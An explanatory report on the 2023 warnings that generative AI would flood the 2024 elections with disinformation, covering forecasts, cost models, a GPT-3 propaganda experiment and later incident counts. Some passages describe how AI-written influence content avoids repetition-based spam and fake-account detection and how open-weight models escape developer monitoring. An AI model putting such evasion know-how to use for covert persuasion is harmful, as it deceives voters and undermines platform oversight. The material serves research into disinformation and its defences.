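# The 2023 warnings that generative AI would flood the 2024 elections, and what happened

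## What was predicted before the 2024 elections

In 2023 and early 2024, researchers, officials, company executives and journalists warned that generative AI would fill the coming election campaigns with convincing falsehoods. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, and the systems that produce text are called language models. The warnings were urgent because an unusually large number of elections were due in 2024, and because the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT was a chatbot that let anyone with a web browser use a capable language model. Some people thought AI might worsen problems that elections already had, while others expected a "tsunami" or compared the threat to an "atomic bomb".

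### The year of elections

Newspapers and research institutes called 2024 the year of elections, often adding that half the world was going to the polls, but they did not all count the same thing. *The Ultimate Election Year* (Ewe, 2023), published in Time magazine, listed at least 64 countries plus the European Union, with about 49% of the world's people between them. The Economist counted 76 countries and 4.2 billion people. Export Finance Australia's *Record elections scheduled in 2024 increase policy uncertainty* (2023) repeated those figures and explained that the votes in Brazil and Turkey would be local. The World Economic Forum's *2024 is a record year for elections* (2023) used a lower count, by the US policy institute Center for American Progress, of 50 countries and more than 2 billion voters.

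Part of the gap comes from different rules for counting elections. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that keeps statistics on voting, leaves the European Parliament vote out of its total of national elections and counts a country twice if it elects a president and a parliament separately. Most of the gap comes from confusing residents, voters and ballots. The 4.2 billion figure is the whole population of the countries concerned, including children. VOA reported that International IDEA later put the number of ballots cast at more than 1.6 billion, in 71 elections plus the European one. Some people voted more than once, so at most about a fifth of humanity took part.

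### What ChatGPT changed, and the five claims

Political fakery is old, and much of it doesn't need AI. A cheap fake is misleading media made by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The Munich Security Conference (2024), in a review of the year's fears, explained that forging pictures or sound had until recently required editing software, the skill to use it and a command of the audience's language. Generative AI tools lowered all these barriers. They also seemed likely to help with influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience, whether or not the message is true.

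Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Many of the people quoted below used the words interchangeably.

They also ran together up to five separate predictions:

- use: campaigns, governments or pranksters would employ generative AI in the elections;
- volume: they would produce a great quantity of false content with it;
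- reach: that content would get in front of many voters;
- effect on votes: it would change how people voted, or who won;
- effect on trust: it would make people less willing to believe news, officials or results.

By the end of 2023, AI-made images had already appeared in experimental American campaign advertisements, so the prediction that generative AI would be used in the 2024 elections was almost certain to come true. The other predictions were less certain, and one could come true without the next. A million fabricated posts could appear online without anyone opening them. Trust could fall even if fakes stayed rare, because once people know that a recording can be faked, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

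### The World Economic Forum's survey

The most elaborate of the warnings came from the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, the Forum surveyed its own network between 4 September and 9 October 2023 and kept 1,490 of the 1,852 responses. About 48% of these respondents worked in the private sector, 19% in academia and 12% in government. The Forum calls them experts, but it did not choose them for their knowledge of elections or AI.

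Survey respondents scored 34 global risks for severity over the next two years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Misinformation and disinformation came first, ahead of extreme weather, and this result made headlines. Its average score was 4.7. Of the 1,312 people who answered this part of the survey, about 16% gave it the top score and about 45% gave it a 4 or less. Interstate armed conflict, in fifth place, averaged 4.2, only half a point lower. Although the margin was small, respondents from business, government, academia, civil society and international organisations all ranked misinformation first or second as groups.

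Respondents were asked how much damage a risk would do, so someone who thought a risk unlikely could still give it a 6. The Forum defined this risk as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely and ends up "shifting public opinion in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". The definition does not include AI. Because it does include wide reach and damage to trust, respondents were rating the harm of false information that had already reached people and influenced them. The two-year horizon ran to 2026, well past the 2024 elections.

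The list also included "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which ranked 29th of 34 over two years and 6th over ten. Two editions later, the Forum suggested that respondents may see AI's harms as distant, or may count them under other headings such as misinformation, so the low two-year ranking does not necessarily show indifference.

A second question came closer to a forecast. It asked respondents to pick, from a list of 20, up to five risks most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2024. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" got 53%, behind extreme weather at 66%. This question covered both AI and the election year, but it measured likelihood only in relative terms, since a respondent who thought all 20 crises improbable could still pick five. The 53% is the share of respondents who chose that risk, not the probability of a crisis. The list also had no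 option for misinformation without AI, so anyone worried about political lying in general had to pick the AI option or write in their own.

The Forum also ran a much larger survey, of over 11,000 business executives in 113 economies, between April and August 2023. It asked them which five of 36 risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. Executives in India put misinformation first. It came 6th in the United States, 11th in Britain and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. All six countries had elections due in that period. In most places, executives worried mainly about the economy. People asked about risks to the world ranked false information higher than did most executives asked about their own country.

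The chapter that the Forum's staff wrote around these numbers went well beyond them, drawing also on contributions from colleagues and on workshops and interviews with outside specialists. Its claims about elections were hedged. It said false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and "could" destabilise the legitimacy of new governments. It stated its claims about the technology as fact. Recent advances had already "enhanced the volume, reach and efficacy of falsified information", and synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies". The chapter said little about changed votes. It described at length the danger that voters would distrust the result and refuse to accept the winner, with unrest or violence to follow.

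The World Economic Forum made a firmer prediction in an article promoting the report. *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* states that misinformation "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process", then quotes the report's hedged sentence about electoral processes.

Later editions allow a check on how closely the ranking tracked the elections.

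| Edition | Misinformation, year ahead | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2nd (AI-generated only) | 1st | 5th | 29th |
| 2025 | 4th | 1st | 5th | 31st |
| 2026 | 5th | 2nd | 4th | 30th |

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) again ranked misinformation first over a two-year horizon, and the Forum noted that concern had stayed high after a year of "super elections". The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked it second, because geoeconomic confrontation (tariffs, sanctions and the like) had risen eight places to overtake it. The year-ahead rankings are hard to compare across reports, because by 2025 respondents were naming a single risk instead of up to five, and the item no longer specified AI. The two-year rankings are more comparable, and misinformation's position barely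 changed. The responses reflected a standing worry about public information, and the 2024 elections are a poor test of it.

### What individuals predicted

Named people made firmer predictions, though often less firm than the headlines suggest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley asked him about language models that can predict survey answers and so help organisations work out what will move voters. Altman replied that this was one of his areas of greatest concern, according to *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*, from the Office of Senator Hawley. Rappler printed a longer version of his answer, in which he spoke of the models' general ability "to manipulate, to persuade, to provide, sort of, one-on-one interactive disinformation". CNN (2023) reported that he reminded the senators that an election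 was a year away and that "these models are getting better". According to VOA Africa (2023), he said "I am nervous about it" and asked for rules on disclosure.

Altman worried that AI could influence votes by persuading people in conversation. He was describing what his company's product could do, and he neither said how likely this was nor predicted a flood of AI-generated content.

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, made the "atomic bomb" comparison, which the Munich Security Conference traces to a Financial Times article of 28 February 2024 and treats as a warning that AI disinformation could disrupt elections. This, too, is a claim about effects on the vote, but it suggests a single well-timed fake that reaches enough voters to decide a contest, rather than a flood of fakes. Digital Watch, in *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections*, reports her more conditional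 warning that a deepfake takes only 30 minutes to make and could undermine fair elections if people used the technique extensively. Speaking in Brussels that April, she placed AI among the "dirty manipulative technologies" that should not decide European elections. Brussels Signal (2024) reported those remarks chiefly as a warning about Russia.

The best-known forecast of volume came from Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, who told the Associated Press in December 2023, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." In the longer version of the story, which Fortune carried, he continues, "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong." *As social media guardrails fade and AI deepfakes go mainstream* (Swenson and Fernando, 2023), the shorter version, keeps the hope but omits the admission, which makes him sound more confident. Etzioni was less definite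 about consequences, offering only scenarios that used the word "could": the president rushed to hospital, a run on the banks, bombings that never happened.

Etzioni's prediction of a tsunami was also only partly about AI. Much of the Associated Press story is about social media companies. The advocacy group Free Press counted 17 policies against hate and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube had dropped between them. The companies had also laid off thousands of people, including some content moderators. Kate Starbird, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, thought that shrinking those teams "sets the stage for things to be worse in 2024 than in 2020". Her prediction could have come true without any deepfakes. Roberta Braga, another researcher in the story, expected old false narratives to be spread with more sophisticated tactics, and hoped that the public had grown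 more resilient.

Campaigners hedged less. In *Generative AI and Elections*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Schroeder and Winters (2023) predicted that generative AI would leave voters "flooded with information and unable to sort out what is real". This prediction covered volume, reach and trust, all without hedging. In the mechanism they described, a sender buys contact lists from data brokers, has a language model write a different message for each group, and sends the messages through automated calls and texts. Because the wording varies, spam filters that look for repetition miss them. They supported the claim about trust with the case of an Indian politician who had cast doubt on real recordings of himself by calling them AI-generated. Their subtitle warned of a "train wreck", but they added that none of this was inevitable and asked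 Congress to act. A warning of this kind is meant to help prevent what it predicts, which matters when judging its accuracy.

Some journalists predicted a flood without attaching conditions. Brussels Signal's *Stand by for the GenAI elections* (2023) said in December that early signs pointed to "a flood of AI-generated, politically-oriented images and video" in an unprepared Europe, and its headline called regulators powerless. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, spoke mainly about trust. According to GZERO Media's *AI vs. truth* (2024), she feared that people would soon be unable to tell fact from fabrication.

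The economist Joshua Gans thought it "pretty much inevitable" that AI-made misinformation would flood the next election cycle, but he expected it to have little influence on people's beliefs. He reasoned that people who know fakes are everywhere discount anything that surprises them.

### What the public expected

The Munich Security Conference noted that in a 2023 survey for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, majorities in all 16 countries surveyed worried about the use of AI to spread disinformation. EU Neighbours East reports that 70% of people in Britain and Germany, and 57% in France, were concerned about the threat that AI and deepfakes pose to elections. These people were not necessarily making a forecast, since people can worry about things they think improbable.

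In September 2023, Schroeder and Winters cited an American poll in which over half of the respondents expected misinformation spread by AI to affect who won the 2024 presidential election. This prediction about the result is the hardest of the five claims to establish, and it is stronger than anything Altman or Etzioni had been willing to assert.

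## Why some expected a flood and others doubted it

The most careful case for expecting AI propaganda appeared in January 2023, before most of the public warnings. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) examined how language models might change covert persuasion. The project was a collaboration between OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms. The report drew on a two-day workshop they held in October 2021 with 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy, and on later research. They did not present it as the participants' agreed view.

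They covered only text, which researchers had studied less than fake images and video. People also found it harder to recognise as AI-made, and access to language models was spreading quickly. Their argument concerns the routine work of writing posts, comments and articles under false names, so it lends little support to fears such as Věra Jourová's of a single devastating deepfake.

### What language models might change

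Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues sorted the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, a scheme that disinformation researchers already used.

Some of those who expected a flood thought cheaper writing would attract groups that could not previously afford an influence operation, and would favour firms that sell such operations. They pointed to a Harvard medical student who in 2019 submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a public consultation in Idaho. Volunteers could not tell these comments from ones written by real people.

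On behaviour, they expected operations to grow and expensive tactics to become cheap. In one field experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, a later OpenAI model. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often than the students' on some topics and equally often on others. The authors also foresaw chatbots that argue with people one at a time, the possibility that worried Sam Altman.

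They expected AI-written propaganda to contain fewer giveaways. Propagandists writing in a foreign language misuse idioms, and to save effort they paste the same text into many accounts. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists had plagiarised one another. A language model can write new text each time.

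To succeed, a propagandist needs a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience open to influence. Most of the later dispute was about distribution and the audience.

The authors doubted that anyone could keep language models away from propagandists. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its use. In September 2022 the largest private models were two to three times the size of the largest open-weight one, but the authors thought that any government, and many companies, could adapt an open-weight model to a narrow task with some extra training. They expected restrictions on commercial models to help only while those models stayed clearly better. Their summary for the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation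 campaigns*, said that propagandists would "likely gravitate towards open-source alternatives".

The authors had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations. They were much less sure how propagandists would use them, and said their projections were "not intended as explicit forecasts". They listed the date when easy tools for generating text would reach the public as a critical unknown, but the release of ChatGPT had largely answered that question by the time the report came out. Of the five claims, they were confident about use, thought greater volume likely, and made no prediction about votes.

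### When AI text is cheaper

The argument about volume rests on cost, which the authors checked with a short calculation. Suppose a propagandist pays staff w dollars an hour, and a person can write H posts an hour. Each post costs w/H. If a language model writes the drafts, the person only checks them, at a rate of R an hour, so each check costs w/R. When a share p of the drafts is usable, the reviewer has to check 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post. That post costs w/(R × p), plus the cost of generating the drafts, which is close to zero if the propagandist uses an existing model. AI is cheaper when

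w/(R × p) < w/H, which simplifies to R/H > 1/p.

If one AI draft in five is usable, AI saves money at any wage once a person can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

In a hypothetical example, someone paid $10 an hour writes 6 posts an hour, so each post costs $1.67. If the same person can instead check 60 AI drafts an hour and half are usable, each usable post costs $0.33. Here R/H is 10, well above the 1/p of 2, and AI cuts the cost of writing by 80%.

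Musser (2023), who co-wrote the report, later put real figures into the test in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press investigations of Russian operations, which gave an average cost of $0.44 per human post. He had no data on how fast propagandists review drafts, so he assumed, based on studies of programmers using AI tools, that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, AI broke even on average when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. A model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, roughly two-thirds of the writing bill. The interval for that saving ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million, so the existence of a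 saving is much more certain than its size.

Musser also estimated how much open-weight models weaken a company's monitoring. If propagandists could choose only between the company's monitored model and human writers, ideal monitoring could raise their costs by up to about $3.5 million over 10 million posts. If they could switch to an open-weight model that performed 90% as well, monitoring would raise their costs by less than $250,000.

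Evidence from a Russian influence operation now fits the cost argument. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that belonged to the operation and posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. Instructions accidentally left in the published text revealed that they then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. Other things may have changed at the site at the same time.

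The extra articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, which lent credibility to more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated one of these, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought yachts. The number of AI-written articles would be a poor measure of how far that story spread.

### The experiment with GPT-3 propaganda

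Cheaply generated text would help propagandists only if readers found it convincing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested this in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and published the results in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three versions.

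The final sample was 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and rated how much they agreed with the main claim of each. They also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading about them, and those responses formed the comparison group.

| What respondents read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
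| GPT-3 articles, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article per topic, improved prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3 did slightly worse than the human propagandists, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once a person discarded the two failures or improved the instructions. The 52.7% figure needs more caution because the researchers picked the best article on each topic after seeing how respondents reacted. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or run tests to find out.

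The researchers thought the experiment might understate the danger, because newer models were better and a real campaign could show people many articles. But it may also overstate the danger. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall, and few respondents can have had settled views on that. Opinions about a presidential candidate are probably harder to change. The researchers also put the articles in front of everyone, whereas a propagandist has to find readers. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the persuasion experiments of 2025 are a better guide to what current models can do.

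### LLaMA and the cost of reaching people

The leak of a Meta language model soon gave the doubters a real case to argue about. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the model, called LLaMA, in February 2023 and offered it to researchers on request, but someone leaked it a week later. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* (2023) describes how programmers immediately began modifying it and how models became small enough to run on a laptop. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had already warned in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that such models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation".

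The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted the warnings. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), they wrote that models slightly weaker than LLaMA had been freely available for years, yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They knew of many cases of students cheating and of automated junk, so they doubted that malicious use was simply going unreported. Crediting the philosopher Seth Lazar, they argued that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They compared these operations to spam, where the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, and suggested that people rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared in the few months after LLaMA leaked.

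Reports of propagandists using language models did emerge. Musser noted that in April 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by mistake, and DC Weekly adopted GPT-3 that September. The earlier lack of reports was therefore no longer evidence against such use, although both cases involved OpenAI's models and neither involved LLaMA. The use of OpenAI's models also fits poorly with the expectation that propagandists would move to open-weight models. Musser had suggested that propagandists may settle for whatever is easiest to set up, even when something else is cheaper.

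The Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that summer, in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, that getting false content into people's feeds is far harder than making it, and that generative AI does not make distribution any easier. Their example was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue tick and looked like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

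In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of writing by 80%. If writing makes up 20% of a campaign's budget, the total falls by only 16%, and a propagandist who reinvested the whole saving could run a campaign about 19% larger. If writing makes up 70% of the budget, the total falls by 56%, and the campaign could more than double. Whether cheaper writing would lead to a flood therefore depends on writing's share of the budget, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not estimate. Musser's model left out distribution, but he thought that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

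A good reply to the distribution argument is that the cost of distribution may depend on the writing. Platforms often find fake accounts through repeated wording, so accounts that never repeat themselves may survive longer and need replacing less often. *Disinformation with LLMs*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, raises the same general concern that language models could change how malicious content spreads as well as how people produce it. But platforms also look at other signals, including how accounts behave, which new wording doesn't hide. In 2023, it was unclear how much varied text lowers the cost of distribution.

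### Whether anyone wants more misinformation

Even if distributing misinformation cost nothing, people would not necessarily read it. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-made misinformation were overblown. They dealt only briefly with a fourth fear, that AI tools' mistakes would mislead well-meaning users, and saw no clear way for those mistakes to spread and become a significant risk to society.

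On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would matter only if people wanted more than they could find, but false stories were already plentiful and free. The average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active group consumed most of the misinformation, and its members stood out for their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions. Generative AI would not create more such people or give anyone more time to read.

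On the quality of fakes, they noted that propagandists had long been able to make fakes more convincing with Photoshop but often had not bothered. They argued that most people got their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes, and that journalists could use AI too. They calculated that, because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. They also doubted that AI would do much for the "liar's dividend", the ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, since politicians had dismissed genuine recordings before, and whether people believe them depends more on partisanship and prior trust.

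On personalisation, they noted that a language model does not by itself have any information about the person it is addressing, and that generative AI does not improve the systems that deliver targeted messages. Studies of targeted political advertising had mostly found small effects.

The argument about quantity is the strongest of the three, but it works best for averages. Average exposure to misinformation can be low even if the people who already seek it out see a great deal, and a small group can decide a close election. The authors also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, so they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere, including in many of the countries voting in 2024.

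### Where the two sides agreed

The disagreement was narrower than the titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that campaigns would use many more deepfakes in 2024. Much like Kate Starbird, they expected that if those deepfakes reached voters, a major reason would be that platforms had pulled back from policing misinformation.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had named both limits that the doubters stressed. They wrote that an operation's success depends on getting content in front of its target, and cited research in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. They also said that measures against the supply of misinformation were only partial solutions while demand for it remained. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they cited research that had found no substantial effect of Russian accounts on American Twitter users' political attitudes. They also warned, as did Simon,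 Altay and Mercier, that exaggerating the danger could make people distrust accurate news.

The two sides disagreed about whether language models could loosen the limits on influence operations. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues thought better and more varied text might partly overcome the poor quality and easy detection that had held earlier operations back. The doubters expected distribution and demand to stay about the same, however good the text became. The two sides also disagreed about the effect on trust. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues thought that even an operation that platforms caught could make people suspicious of genuine sources, so it might do harm without persuading anyone. Simon, Altay and Mercier put more weight on the institutions that had kept most news accurate through earlier changes in technology.

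The doubters disagreed about how much of a threat conversations with chatbots posed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model's ability to hold personalised, persuasive conversations was probably its biggest threat for disinformation and fraud, ahead of cheaper text. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but called the possibility "entirely speculative at the moment".

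## What was counted in the 2024 elections

Almost everyone who looked for generative AI in the 2024 elections found some, so the prediction that people would use it came true. Linzer (2025), writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, put the number of uses in the hundreds. To avoid arrest, journalists in Venezuela used AI-made newsreaders to present reports on a contested election. A fake video showed President Biden threatening South Africa with sanctions if its ruling party won. The amount of false content AI produced and who saw it are harder to establish, partly because the counts covered different things.

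### How widely people used AI

Most of the evidence about how generative AI was used comes from lists of incidents. The technology magazine WIRED kept one, which Kapoor and Narayanan analysed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Another is the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*. The longest is in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made narrower counts. The trade publication TechInformed reported one of these, and the IET, a professional body for engineers, reported the others in *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

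| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Known uses of AI for political content in 2024 elections | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes and other AI use around elections since September 2023 | 133 |
| IPIE | Reported political uses in the 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024 | 215 |
| Alan Turing Institute, May 2024 | National elections since January 2023 with AI interference | 19 of 112 |
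| Alan Turing Institute, British election | Confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute, EU and French elections | Viral cases of the same kind | 11 |

IPIE (2025) said in a press release that it took its incidents from media reports around the world and that a scientific panel had vetted them. Four-fifths of the 50 countries had at least one incident. The Turing researchers found interference in only 17% of elections, but they stopped counting in May 2024, and interference is a narrower category than AI use.

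IPIE presented its total as evidence of widespread use, whereas CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites the same total as "just 215" instances. Both descriptions fit, because an average of about four incidents per country is very few for a national campaign, yet 40 countries had at least one. A single doctored clip is enough to put a country among the 40, so the four-fifths figure is good evidence that AI was used but hardly indicates how much.

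CIVICUS is wrong to call all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them, foreign actors produced a fifth, and 46% had no known source. IPIE's figure that 69% of incidents were harmful depends on how people portrayed the incidents, and it may be inflated because a fake scandal is more likely to make the news than a translated speech.

Some of the heaviest use of AI was open. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) described prolific use in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where candidates sent voters AI-made audio and video messages. The party of Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, Imran Khan, used a copy of his voice to deliver speeches he could not give in person. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. *The good, the bad, and the obscure*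 (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) sorted the incidents from two trackers by purpose, with categories that include informing, campaigning and dissenting as well as disinforming and defaming.

These lists include a case only if somebody noticed the AI. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* points out that campaigns often have little reason to disclose their use of AI, and the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, notes that outsiders have trouble monitoring WhatsApp and Telegram. The lists probably capture cloned voices and odd-looking videos better than comments written by a language model, which Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had mainly expected.

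### How much false content AI produced

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the 78 cases on WIRED's worldwide list by intent. They classed a case as deceptive if, for example, it showed a candidate saying something the candidate had never said. They classed parodies, chatbots' mistakes and open use by campaigns as non-deceptive. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently trying to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his messages to voters and had a cloned voice read them aloud. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams using politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception.

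For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. The cost was never more than a few hundred dollars. One supposed AI video actually featured a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in 2023 that AI would not bring a wave of misinformation, and judging whether a case was meant to deceive leaves some room for discretion, but their cost estimates are hard to dispute for single fakes. The estimates don't settle whether AI makes deception cheaper in bulk, because spending a few hundred dollars on each of 10,000 posts would be prohibitively expensive.

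Measuring AI's share of false content also requires counting the falsehoods made without it. The News Literacy Project, an education charity, did this for the American presidential race in *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. It catalogued 941 falsehoods, and only 6% of them, or about 56, involved AI. The most common tactic, with 147 cases, was to assert something without any evidence.

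The News Literacy Project aimed to include in its *Misinformation Dashboard* (2024) every viral election falsehood its staff could find, partly by following the work of fact-checkers. It left out the candidates' own false claims. Including them would probably have made AI's share even smaller, since candidates don't need AI to lie in a speech.

A catalogue of separate falsehoods can miss how often people repeat or illustrate each one. Tuquero (2024) wrote in *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, that AI-made pictures "flooded the internet" after Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. This was a flood of a sort, but the pictures illustrated a lie that politicians were already spreading.

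Cheap fakes were much more common than deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan report a ratio of seven to one in the News Literacy Project's data, roughly ten to one at an Indian fact-checking organisation and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. In one Indian example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

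The lowest estimate came from Meta, whose president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during major elections, including those in the United States, India, Britain and the EU. His wording appears to compare AI content on those topics with misinformation on every topic, including health hoaxes, so AI's share of political misinformation may have been higher. Meta gave no underlying numbers, and the figure can include AI content only if fact-checkers chose to examine it and recognised it as AI-made.

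Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of leading American politicians in the month before the US vote. Many people wanted such pictures, but some may have wanted them only as a joke.

The United States had more viral AI disinformation than the countries that voted earlier. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of a later Turing report, quotes the researchers as calling the American volumes "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate".

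### How many people saw it

The influence operations that companies caught using AI mostly had tiny audiences. In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations that did not appear to have gained meaningful reach by using the company's models. By October, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, some of them run by hackers. Four had produced some election content, and only one, in Rwanda, dealt solely with elections.

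OpenAI rated all the election-related operations Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. One was an Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments about the US campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) found no sign that it had a meaningful audience, and most of the social media posts the company identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. Of the deceptive activity described in the October report, a hoax about the use of AI had the greatest reach on social media.

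OpenAI knew only about the misuse it caught on its own models. Meta could monitor accounts on its platforms regardless of which model they used, and it removed about 20 new covert operations in 2024. It found that AI had given such operations only small gains in productivity. But Clegg noted that fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, were posted on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's platforms, so Meta's figures describe some of the less affected platforms.

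Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024) allows a comparison between fakes made with and without AI. In September 2024, Russian-language accounts posted a video in which an AI-made copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked Trump over the attempts to kill him. It got tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT shared it. A staged video accusing Harris of a hit-and-run got millions of impressions. The gap is large, though an impression only means that a post appeared on a screen.

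A third video falsely accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault and drew nearly 5 million views in less than a day. Microsoft thought a Russian group had probably made it, but researchers were unsure how much of it was manipulated, or how. If AI played a large part in making it, the hit-and-run comparison understates how successful AI fakes were.

Microsoft's assessments changed little over the year. In April, Microsoft reported in *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* that fears about deepfake videos had not come true, and that fake audio and simpler AI edits were more likely to work. By August, Microsoft (2024) had seen nearly all the groups it tracked try AI, and many of them return to simpler methods.

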